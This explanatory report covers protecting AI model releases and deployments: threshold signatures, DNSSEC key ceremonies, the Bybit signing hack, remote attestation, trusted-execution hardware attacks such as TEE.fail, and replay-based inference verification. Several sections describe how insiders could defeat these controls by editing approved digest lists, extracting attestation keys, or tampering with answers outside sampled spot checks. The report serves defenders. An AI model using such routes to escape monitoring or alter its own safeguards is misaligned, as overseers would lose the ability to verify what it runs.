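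Another of the Board's recommendations applies directly to AI releases. Microsoft's servers checked only a token's signature, so they accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued. Google keeps a database of many of the credentials it issues, so it can reject a forgery that has no matching record. An AI company can get similar protection by having its servers require proof that a release is in the transparency log.

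### Splitting a key into shares

*Secret sharing*, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, is a better way to divide a key among five people than cutting it into five pieces. If the key were cut up, each piece would reveal part of it, and losing any piece would make the key useless. Shamir's method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic here keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The person dealing out the shares picks two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and writes:

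f(x) = 7 + 4x + 2x²

Holder 1 receives f(1), which is 13. The other four receive 6, 3, 4 and 9. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover it by combining their shares:

3 × 13 − 3 × 6 + 1 × 3 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7

Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. If only holders 1 and 2 cooperate, they can work out that the secret is 4 plus holder 3's share. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and so could the secret, so they have learned nothing about it. Real keys use numbers with more than 70 digits.

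Secret sharing works well for backups but less well for everyday signing. To sign a release, the holders have to combine three shares on one computer. That computer then holds the whole key, and malicious software on it can copy the key. The computer that created the shares also held the whole key.

### Signing without assembling the key

A *threshold signature* removes the need to put the key together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a widely discussed version, FROST, in which a set number of holders cooperate to compute one signature. It builds on the Schnorr signature, whose main formula is:

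z = r + c × s

Here, s is the private key, r is a random number used only once, and c is a number that depends on the message. The formula uses only addition and multiplication, so each holder can compute part of z separately. The table continues the example above for a message that gives c = 5, using a simplified form of FROST.

| Holder | Share | Multiplier | Random number | Part of the signature |
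|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 4 + 5 × 3 × 13 = 199, remainder 12 |
| 2 | 6 | −3 | 9 | 9 − 5 × 3 × 6 = −81, remainder 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 + 5 × 1 × 3 = 17, remainder 0 |

The parts add up to 16. Someone with the whole key would get the same result, because the random numbers add up to 15, and 15 + 5 × 7 = 50, which leaves a remainder of 16. The random numbers keep the shares secret. Without them, holder 3 would send 15, and anyone could divide by 5 to find the share.

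Signing with FROST takes two rounds of communication. First the holders exchange disguised versions of their random numbers, which they need to calculate c. Then each holder computes its part of the signature for that message. The full protocol also ties the random numbers to the message and the group of signers, which blocks forgeries that combine several signing sessions. The holders can also generate their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists anywhere.

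The server receives an ordinary signature and checks it with one public key. The signature doesn't show which three people signed, so the company has to record that separately.

Many companies use a simpler arrangement, in which they keep a single key in an HSM and program an approval server to request a signature only after three people agree. The approval server can apply detailed rules, such as requiring one approver from the safeguards team. But anyone who takes control of it can skip the approvals, while two FROST holders can't produce a signature even if they control every other computer in the company. A third option is to give five people separate keys and have the servers require three valid signatures, as The Update Framework allows. This shows who signed, but every server has to store five public keys.

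### How much safer is three of five?

Threshold schemes generally assume that an attacker controls fewer holders than the threshold, as IRTF's *FROST* (2023), an earlier draft of the specification, points out. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of five holders, independently. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance of compromising exactly three is:

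10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%

The much smaller chances of compromising four or five bring the total to about 0.12%. A single key with one holder would fail 5% of the time, about 43 times as often.

A higher threshold is safer against attackers but makes it harder to gather enough signers. The last column below assumes each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, again independently. Both percentages are invented.

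| Signers needed | Attacker controls enough holders | Too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five key shares to sign looks like a sensible compromise, especially if the company has signed a stricter release in advance for emergencies. Holders can also lose their shares permanently. The company can still sign after two losses, but after a third it could not sign anything its servers accept, so it should replace a lost share immediately.

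The weak assumption is again independence, here that an attack on one holder doesn't make attacks on the others more likely to succeed. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker slips malicious code into signing software that all five holders use, the overall risk rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring all five signatures would lower that only to 1%. The risk also rises if three of the holders work for one company whose administrators can install software on the holders' computers. If an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over an administrator's account, the overall risk exceeds 5%, slightly worse than with a single key.

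In July 2024, thieves took about $230 million from WazirX, an Indian cryptocurrency exchange that had an arrangement of this kind. Its wallet needed four signatures, and three of the signers worked for WazirX, according to the MSMT, a team from eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea. The fourth signature came from an outside company, Liminal. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had compromised the three WazirX devices, and some researchers suspect that the attackers altered the requests before the signers received them. If so, it would not have helped much if those three signers had worked for separate companies.

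If employees of an AI company hold all the key shares, their shared boss can order three of them to sign. The company could prevent this by giving shares to outsiders and setting the threshold so that at least one outsider has to take part, but this would slow down every release.

### The DNSSEC root ceremony

The internet's domain name system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC signs the answers so that computers can detect false ones, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the nonprofit ICANN, uses that key in *key ceremonies* held in public.

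Filip, of the Czech domain registry, describes four signing ceremonies a year, which alternate between sites in Virginia and California and are all on video. One in May 2022 took 14 people six hours. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, prepares a file of the public keys it will use in the next quarter. At the ceremony, participants sign that file with the root key.

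The HSM and the smart cards that activate it are in separate safes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) assigns the combinations to different staff and forbids the ceremony administrator from entering the room alone. Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers with no ties to IANA, ICANN or Verisign, and three of them must take part. Their smart cards are in safe deposit boxes that need two physical keys, one from the officer and one from IANA, as APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) explains. Before the HSM signs, a Verisign representative reads the file's digest aloud as a list of words, and everyone in the room can compare it with the one on the screen.

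Here a device that holds the whole key enforces the approval rule, so this arrangement is closer to the approval server than to FROST. LACNIC's *A Theatrical Plot and a Secret Key*, an account from Latin America's address registry, describes the root key as never leaving the HSM, which is true of the usable key. APNIC also mentions an encrypted backup on a smart card, and seven more volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts it.

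According to the Internet Society, if too few officers can attend a ceremony, ICANN staff can drill open the deposit boxes, tear open the tamper-evident bags and use the smart cards themselves. The officers therefore can't stop ICANN from using the key, but they would find the damage at the next ceremony. An AI company could also adopt an emergency procedure that always leaves evidence for outsiders.

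A six-hour meeting every quarter is too infrequent for an AI service that changes its thresholds every week. DNSSEC solves a similar problem with two layers of keys. The root key signs Verisign's working keys, which Verisign uses for daily changes. An AI company could hold a ceremony every three months to approve the next release key, then keep that key in an HSM connected to its release system. If someone misused the release key, the company could revoke it and approve another without changing the root public key on every server.

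### Bybit: three valid signatures on the wrong transaction

Bybit kept much of its cryptocurrency in a wallet that released money only after three people had signed. The signers used a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The MSMT reports that in early February 2025, North Korean hackers sent malicious code to a Safe{Wallet} developer, probably by posing as recruiters with a pre-employment test. They used the developer's computer to reach the company's cloud account and alter the web page's code. The FBI also blames North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

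*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) examines the altered code. The page worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When one of them approved a transfer, the code saved a copy of the genuine transaction and sent a different one to the signer's device. After the signer approved that one, the code attached the new signature to the genuine transaction and passed it on, so the next signer presumably also saw a routine transfer. On February 21, once they had three signatures, the attackers submitted the substituted transaction. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with their own, and they emptied the wallet.

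The signers' devices could have shown the substitution, but only in a form that is hard to read. Some devices display only a digest, and others list the transaction's fields, mostly as long strings of characters. The most important change, from 0 to 1 in a single field, let outside code rewrite the wallet. Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had used the same setting for a legitimate transaction in January, so even a careful signer might have accepted it.

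The Bybit attackers deceived all the signers by compromising the one web page they relied on, so nobody had to steal a private key. The wallet correctly counted three valid signatures, and FROST would have produced a valid signature too. An interim investigation by the security company Sygnia found no compromise of Bybit's own systems, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

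### Signing a digest nobody can read

People who sign AI releases have the same difficulty, because a tampered release's digest looks just as random as the genuine one's. If the release system shows all five signers a harmless list of changes but sends their devices the tampered release's digest, they will probably sign it.

In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits recommends that signers make a second check by recomputing the digest on a separate, secure computer and comparing every character with the digest on the signing device. Trail of Bits was writing a day before Sygnia's findings came out, so it was partly guessing at Bybit's practices and assumed malware on the signers' devices. The advice is sound whether or not those assumptions were right, because signers no longer rely on one screen.

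For an AI release, each signer would download the approved files, assemble the manifest on that second computer and calculate its digest. Comparing all 64 characters is tedious, so signers will be tempted to check only the first eight. An attacker can find a harmful file that matches eight characters in about 4 billion attempts, which takes a modern graphics processor a few seconds. If the signer can scan the digest from the device's screen, a program can compare all 64 characters.

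Matching digests show that the device is about to sign the files on the second computer, but the signer still needs to know what is in them. That computer should list every difference from the last release in plain terms, such as "blocking threshold: 2.5 to 5". For weights, it can only compare their digest with the one in the signed build record. The signers should preferably use checking programs from different teams, or a single altered program could mislead all of them, as the web page did at Bybit.

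People will sometimes sign without looking, however good the display is. Rivas and colleagues suggest adding an automatic service that checks each transaction against fixed policies. An AI company's version could reject any release that raises a threshold or lengthens the exemption list unless that change has separate approval. The service has to read the files being signed rather than a description of them. Safe{Wallet}'s server apparently accepted signatures that didn't match the transactions they came with, and the company later added a check for this.

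Trail of Bits also suggests a time lock, which delays a transaction so that staff can stop it. AI servers could wait an hour before loading a signed release that loosens a safeguard, and alert a second team in the meantime. A release that tightens a safeguard could load immediately.

### Keyless signing

Sigstore, the open-source project behind the model-signing tool described earlier, lets people sign files without storing a private key. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or an employer's login system. The signer's computer makes a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the login. The computer signs the file, records the signature in a transparency log and deletes the private key. A server later checks the signature and the certificate, confirms from the log that the signing took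 place within those ten minutes, and compares the name on the certificate with the one it expects.

This leaves no long-lived release key that a thief could copy or an administrator could forget to rotate. But anyone who can log in as the approved signer, or produce the identity provider's proof that the signer has logged in, can now sign a release. Storm-0558 could forge such proof for almost any user. With an equivalent key for an AI company's login system, it could have obtained valid signing certificates in employees' names. The company might notice the forged release in the log only after its servers had loaded it.

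Sigstore itself needs long-lived keys for issuing certificates and running its log. Its founders protected the system's root by giving keys to five people from different organizations and requiring three of them to sign any change. For an AI company, keyless signing probably suits routine builds best, where the alternative is often a key stored in a file on the build machine. A release that changes the safeguards should still require several people to sign it.

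### What AI companies have published

No leading AI developer seems to have published who holds the signing keys for its model releases, whether those keys are stored in HSMs, or how many people are needed to sign a release. Anthropic's published security measures do include keys, but they are used to identify individual employees, not to approve releases.

Microsoft, which both develops and hosts AI models, has published more since 2023, though about its login systems. It moved the keys that sign access tokens into HSMs and other hardware-backed protection, with automatic rotation (*Securing our future*, 2025). It later moved about 95% of the machines that sign for its business login service to processors that isolate programs from the machine's owner (*Secure Future Initiative what's new*). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) mentions that the company also offers an HSM for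 AI workloads, but does not describe how Microsoft signs its own models.

An AI company could disclose how many holders are needed to use its signing key, the key's rotation schedule and whether any holder works outside the company. It could leave out the holders' names, because publishing them would give phishers a list of people to deceive. Companies may fear that the other details would also help attackers, but the DNSSEC operators' key is at least as attractive a target, and *DNSSEC Information* lists the scripts, audit logs and photographs they publish from their key ceremonies.

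## Proving what a server has loaded

A server can reject tampered releases by checking signatures and version numbers, but an administrator who controls the server can install software that skips those checks. The company therefore needs evidence from something the administrator can't reprogram. In *remote attestation*, hardware in the server signs digests of the software the server has loaded, and another computer checks the signed digests before trusting the server.

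Apple has used attestation since 2024 for the servers behind its AI features, and its devices refuse to send requests to a server that fails the check. Attestation relies on private keys inside the chips. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted such keys using less than $1,000 of equipment and used them to pass off unprotected machines as protected ones.

### From power-on to a signed report

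A computer starts in stages, each loading the next. In a *measured start-up*, each stage computes the digest of the next one before running it, and sends the digest to a security chip or a protected part of the processor. For a server running release 42 from the earlier example, the chain might look like this.

| Stage | What it measures before starting or loading it |
|---|---|
| Code built into the chip | Firmware |
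| Firmware | Boot loader |
| Boot loader | Operating system |
| Operating system | The program that loads the model |
| Loading program | The manifest of release 42 |

The hardware combines the digests in a *register*, a stored value that software can change only by this rule:

new value = H( old value, new digest )

where H is a hash function. The register goes back to its starting value only when the machine restarts. Suppose an administrator installs an operating system that never checks signatures. The boot loader is still genuine, so it records the digest of the altered system before starting it. From then on the altered system can submit false digests for every later stage, but it can't remove its own. To bring the register back to the approved value, it would have to find an input that hashes to that value, which is infeasible.

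A *verifier*, a computer the company or a customer trusts, then sends the server a random number it has never used before. The hardware signs the register's value together with that number and returns the result, called an *attestation report*. The random number prevents replay, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. Without it, an attacker could save a report from Monday, before tampering with the server, and present it on Tuesday.

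The verifier checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate, checks the random number, and compares the register with the approved value. The server also sends a plain list of everything it measured. The verifier can repeat the hashing to confirm that the list is complete and see which stage differs.

A tampered machine could still forward the random number to an honest server and return that server's report as its own. To prevent this, the honest server generates a new key pair in protected memory, and the hardware includes the public key in the signed report. The verifier encrypts whatever it sends next with that public key, so the tampered machine can't read it.

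The design study *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses this exchange to protect model weights. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a machine with an approved report. This works well against theft but less well against a saboteur who wants the service to run a different model, because running that model doesn't require the key to the real one. To protect integrity, the company running the service also has to encrypt users' requests so that only servers with an approved report can read them.

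### What the digest has to cover

The loading program usually runs in a container, but measuring the container alone does not verify the model or its safety settings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that contains no secrets and can run many different models. This is good engineering, since the loader rarely needs to change and outsiders can inspect it, but its digest is the same whichever model it loads. A server with the approved loader, a poisoned model, an empty system prompt and a blocking threshold of 5 would have the same container digest as a server correctly running release 42.

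Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a working chat system from a Stanford laboratory. The user's computer checks that the server has a genuine AMD processor and a genuine NVIDIA H100, both in protected mode, and compares the digest of the server's software image with one that the laboratory has published. The digest identifies the model's weights and system prompt only if they are part of that image.

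A company can close the gap by building its release key into the loader, so that the loader rejects any manifest without a valid signature. It can also have the loader add the manifest's digest to the register, so that the verifier can identify which release is running. The table shows which changes the verifier or the loader would detect.

| What the report covers | Edited container | Swapped weights | Raised threshold | Old signed release |
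|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Container that checks the manifest's signature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it also checks the version |
| Container and manifest digest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows assume that the server takes its weights and settings only from files in the manifest. If the server instead reads the threshold from a database every minute, someone can edit the database without changing the register. For an exemption list that changes daily, the loader can add the digest of each new list to the register, and the verifier can then ask for a new report.

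Measurement, like a signature check at loading, misses later changes in memory. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a system for detecting cheats in Linux games, measures files as they load, and tests confirmed that it does not detect code injected into a running program. An AI server therefore also needs hardware that prevents administrators from accessing the program's memory.

### Isolating a program from the machine's owner

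A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and administrators, and can attest to what it runs. Early versions such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed purpose-built software, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so most existing software runs without changes. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's administrators never hold.

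For large models, the isolation has to extend to the GPUs. NVIDIA's H100 and newer Blackwell chips have a protected mode in which the GPU encrypts its traffic to and from the processor and produces its own attestation report. Asad and Grunseid explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that a verifier needs reports from both the GPU and the processor. The GPU's report shows that the chip is genuine and in protected mode, while the processor's report identifies the software that controls which weights the GPU receives.

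Measurements of how much protected mode slows an H100 GPU vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found that it produced 4% to 8% less text per second, with smaller losses on larger batches. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on one H100. Output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (word fragments) per second for a small model, Mistral-7B, and from 994 to 820 for the larger Qwen3-30B, losses of 15% and 17%. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower figure. The wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%, respectively. Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned start-up software, was switched off during these tests, so a fully locked-down server might perform differently.

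On eight Blackwell B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured performance losses in protected mode of 1% to 3% with software they had tuned and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an obvious interest in low figures, but they also explain what causes the slowdown. In protected mode, each command from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step of text generation, protected mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the processor recorded all the commands once and sent them as a single batch, the step took only 4% longer. Calculation on the GPU hardly slowed down. Training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13%, because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data.

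A company that now needs 1,000 GPUs to serve its users would need about 31 more at a loss of 3%, and about 176 more at a loss of 15%. Adding 31 GPUs seems reasonable for the protection, but a company short of chips might well decide to wait if it needed 176. Most of the difference, though, seems to come from software that engineers can fix.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones and computers run small AI models locally and send harder requests to servers. Apple built the server system, Private Cloud Compute, to keep users' data private, even from its own staff. The checks that enforce this privacy also protect integrity, because a server with altered software can't pass them.

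Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a server can prove what it has loaded. Apple publishes a transparency log containing the digests of all code that runs on the servers. When a user's device has a request, a load balancer offers it a selection of servers. The device checks that each server has a valid certificate and that its attested digests match a release in the log. It then encrypts the request's key so that only servers that pass both checks can read it. If an Apple engineer installed a version that wasn't in the log, the server would start but couldn't decrypt the requests it received.

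Apple also removed the tools that administrators normally use to change a running machine. The servers have no remote login or debugging mode, and they can't load new code after start-up. Model files get the same integrity protection as the operating system. Apple publishes the software images so that outside researchers can examine them, and it provides a simulated server that runs on a Mac. It allows itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to publish the image, so a harmful release could run for three months before any outsider could inspect it, but by then Apple could not remove the release from the log unnoticed.

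The security company Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that the guarantee to users is limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and controls the devices that do the checking. A few insiders with enough authority could in principle certify a false server. Apple has since commissioned an independent audit of its controls over preparing the servers for use. This helps, but users still depend on Apple and its auditor.

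In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. The new servers run models that Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini, on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data if compromised must have attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every machine in the fleet, and only Apple can approve the software. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Google and Apple wrote an open-source version of the software that manages the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

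This is the most extensive deployment of attestation for AI so far, and it has already had a serious flaw. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, describes how one of the company's researchers attacked the program that sets up a server during start-up. The program downloads software packages according to a configuration file. The function that should have validated part of the file was empty, and the digest for each package was optional, so an attacker who supplied the file could leave the digest out. In Apple's research environment, the researcher used this flaw to write files with full administrator rights and redirect the server's operational data to an outside machine. Apple paid a $150,000 reward. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records that an attacker needed a privileged position on the network and that Apple has fixed the flaw.

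The faulty program was part of Apple's approved release, so its digest would have matched the log. The researcher used Apple's tools for outside inspection to find the flaw, which is a good reason to publish the software as well as its digest.

Whether attestation would protect a safety threshold on these servers depends on where Apple keeps it. Apple's security guide includes an appendix on services whose configuration can change while they run, according to the contents list reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. A threshold stored in that kind of configuration would need its own signature and entry in the attestation report.

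### Anthropic's design and the list of approved digests

Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design for protecting users' data and the model's weights from the cloud company that owns the servers, and users' data from the model's developer. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system of the same kind, describes the design as "high-level". Anthropic does not seem to have announced that it serves Claude this way. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic launch such a service by mid-2027 at about 70%.

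The paper is most useful here for its list of ways to defeat the system without breaking the hardware. The key server's policy lists the digests for which it will release the decryption key. Anyone who can edit the policy can add a digest, and an intruder who takes over one administrator's cloud account may be able to do so. The paper discusses this as a way to steal weights, but it works just as well for tampering. If an insider adds the digest of a modified loader to the policy, that loader will pass attestation.

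The list therefore needs at least as much protection as the release key. The verifier could accept only digests that appear in both a signed release and the transparency log, and software could require two people to approve any edit to the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest moving the key server onto a machine that the developer owns, or into a TEE. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping it offline except when a server needs to load the weights. Keeping it offline would also hinder a covert restart with different software, but it would slow recovery from a crash.

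The company also has to remove old digests from the list. If a loader had a security flaw and its digest is still listed, an attacker can start the old loader, obtain a valid report, and then exploit the flaw. This is the rollback attack again, except that it also exposes the secrets of servers that have already moved to the new loader. Those servers no longer have the flaw, but the key server would send the same key to the old loader.

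Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want the loader's build to be reproducible, so that the approved list can't contain the digest of a version that someone altered during the build.

### Three hardware attacks in 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker opens the server and fits a small circuit board, an *interposer*, between the memory modules and their slots. The attacker can then observe or redirect the encrypted data passing between the processor and memory.

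Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit a choice that chip designers made for speed. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. An observer can recognize repeated values and gradually work out secrets, including the private key that signs attestation reports. A software update won't be enough to fix this, because the processor's encryption circuits would have to change.

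| Attack | Equipment cost | Affected products | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Undermined it, so a modified program could pass as the original |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Extracted attestation keys, which also defeated NVIDIA's check |

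TEE.fail matters most for current AI servers. The Hacker News (2025) quotes its discoverers saying that in some cases they extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's or AMD's systems still rated as trustworthy. With those keys, they could run an AI workload without protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. The GPU's protected mode relies on the server's CPU being trustworthy, so they did not have to break the GPU itself.

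Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel (2025) said the new research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as the platforms to which the researchers had extended their method. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to provide mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

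Some attacks use only software, so no one has to open the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts the secret from which an older AMD processor, the EPYC Milan, derives its attestation keys. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives an earlier Intel example, the ÆPIC Leak, which let attackers forge reports. The same paper adds that no attestation scheme can rule out a manufacturer secretly helping a spy agency produce valid reports for a fake machine.

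### When the suspect works in the data centre

Intel and AMD's position is defensible if the attacker is an outsider. *TEE Anchor* points out that someone who can't touch the machine can't install an interposer, so well-guarded data centres are more resistant. But a technician who replaces faulty memory opens servers every day and can carry a memory module without arousing suspicion.

Guards may not help even against outsiders if the verifier accepts a report from any genuine chip. An attacker could buy a server of the right model, extract its key at home, and use the key to sign false reports for a tampered machine elsewhere. The verifier should therefore accept only chips that the company has registered as its own, so that an attacker has to get at one of those machines. Apple's ledger of hardware serves this purpose. Apple also requires two independent vendors, so a key from an Intel processor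 alone should not be enough for the most sensitive components.

Apple, unlike Intel and AMD, includes sophisticated physical attackers in its threat model. It takes high-resolution images of the components of servers for its own data centres, then seals each machine with a tamper switch. Several teams check the machines again on arrival, with an outside observer present. Apple also prevents the load balancer from sending a specific user's requests to a specific server. This protects privacy better than integrity, because an attacker who compromised one server could not use it to spy on a particular person but could still alter the answers given to any users who reached it.

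Attestation remains much stronger against employees who work remotely. To defeat it, an engineer with full administrator rights but no access to the building would need a software flaw like the one in the older AMD processors, or control of the approved list. It makes sense for a company to keep the two kinds of access apart, so that nobody who can deploy software to the AI servers can also physically open them. A technician who has extracted a key would still need an accomplice or a stolen account to run a tampered release.

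### Genuine, approved and safe

A successful check supports the claims that the report is genuine, because a real chip signed it, and that the digests match the approved ones. The hardware attacks undermine the first claim, and an insider can make the second meaningless by editing the approved list.

Attestation can't show that the approved configuration is safe. If two reviewers mistakenly approve a blocking threshold of 5 and the company signs the release, every server will load it and attest to it correctly. The same goes for a model with a backdoor that nobody found before release. Attestation can even spread such flaws more reliably, since it ensures that every server runs the approved version.

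Readers can judge whether the prompts that xAI posts on GitHub are sensible, but they can't tell whether Grok's servers use them.

With attestation, xAI could include the digest of the live prompt in each server's report, and anyone could compare it with the digest of the file on GitHub. Most people could not use these reports directly, because they read Grok's replies on X without connecting to the server that generated them, and one server's report does not cover the others. xAI could have each server sign its replies with a key named in its attestation report. A program could then check that a particular post came from a server with the published prompt.

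Even this would have missed Grok's failure in July 2025 if the report had covered only the prompt file, because the harmful instructions came in through upstream code. Outsiders could have told what instructions Grok was receiving only if the servers had also attested to that code and xAI had published it or shown it to an auditor.

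## Checking that outputs came from the approved model

Attestation depends on keys inside chips, and someone who can open the server may be able to extract them. A company can get separate evidence through *inference verification*, which checks the text its servers produce. The company logs requests and answers, picks some at random, and recalculates the answers on a trusted machine with the approved weights and settings. If the logged answers differ from the recalculated ones by more than rounding can explain, something on the servers has changed.

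Checking outputs is difficult mainly because servers running the approved model can give slightly different outputs for the same input. Several methods published since 2025 can distinguish this variation from the effects of a changed model, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had a prototype running on its live service. Outsiders who don't have the weights can check much less.

### Replaying a sample of the traffic

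*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for companies that run their own models. It is designed to catch an intruder who smuggles the weights out inside ordinary answers, but it can also reveal a swapped model. For each request, the server that handles traffic to and from the model logs the input, the output, the model release, the code version and the *seed*, a number from which the software generates its random choices. An isolated verification server replays a random selection of these requests, and the security team investigates any large discrepancy.

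Replaying an answer is faster than generating it. A model generates one token at a time, with a separate pass through the weights for each. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can feed in the question and answer together and get the model's prediction for every position in one pass. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that replay processes three to ten times as many tokens per second as generation does. The verifier also predicts each token from the logged text before it, so one disagreement doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

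The procedure works only if an intruder on the model servers can't alter the log, reach the verification server or predict which answers that server will replay. An intruder who knew which ones would be replayed could tamper with all the others. The verification server can run slow, locked-down software because no user is waiting for its results.

The verifier should take the system prompt, temperature and other settings from the signed release, and only the conversation from the log. If it copies the entire input from the log, it also copies any line that someone has slipped into the prompt, and the replay will match the logged output. Such a check would have missed the line about Musk and Trump that an employee added to Grok's prompt in February 2025.

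By the time of the replay, the user has usually read the answer. Inference verification can therefore shorten an attack but not prevent it.

### How much traffic to recheck

If an attacker alters k answers and the company rechecks a fraction π of its traffic at random, the chance that at least one altered answer is in the sample is about:

P = 1 − (1 − π)^k

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes spot checks on fine-tuning and inference. In its example, 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation are altered, and checking ten blocks finds at least one altered block about 65% of the time.

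One altered answer may not be enough evidence, because it can differ only slightly from an honest one. Rinberg and colleagues therefore calculate how much traffic a company must sample to collect 1,000 altered answers. They assume a service that sends a terabyte of text a day as 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each. The table applies their assumptions to three rates of substitution.

| Share of answers from the wrong model | Rechecks for a 95% chance of including one | Rechecks to include 1,000 on average | The latter as a share of one day's traffic |
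|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10,000 | 0.002% |
| 1% | 299 | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 10 million | 2% |

Even the replay rate in the last row, 2% of traffic, would add under 1% to the service's computing, because replaying a request takes at most a third of the usual computing.

Random sampling is much less likely to catch an attacker who swaps the model for only one customer. If that customer receives 60 answers a day and the company rechecks 0.02% of its traffic, the chance that the sample includes any of the 60 is 1.2% a day, and one answer might not be enough to tell whether the model was swapped. The company could also recheck a minimum number of answers from every account and server. The security team then has to decide how to group the evidence. Rinberg and colleagues point out that no single grouping is right, because an attack might affect one user, one processor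 or the first word of everyone's answers.

### Why an honest server gives different answers

The obvious test is to rerun the request and check whether the text is identical. If the model samples tokens at random, the verifier needs the original seed. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so in principle the answers should match without a seed.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested whether Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one came up 78 times, so two runs of the untampered model would have matched less than 8% of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace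 as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

As in training, the underlying cause is rounding combined with a varying order of addition. A server groups requests that arrive together into a *batch*, and its software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, so their activity can change the answer a user gets. Many engineers believed that the order varied because the parts of a GPU finish their work at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this hardly matters when a model is answering requests.

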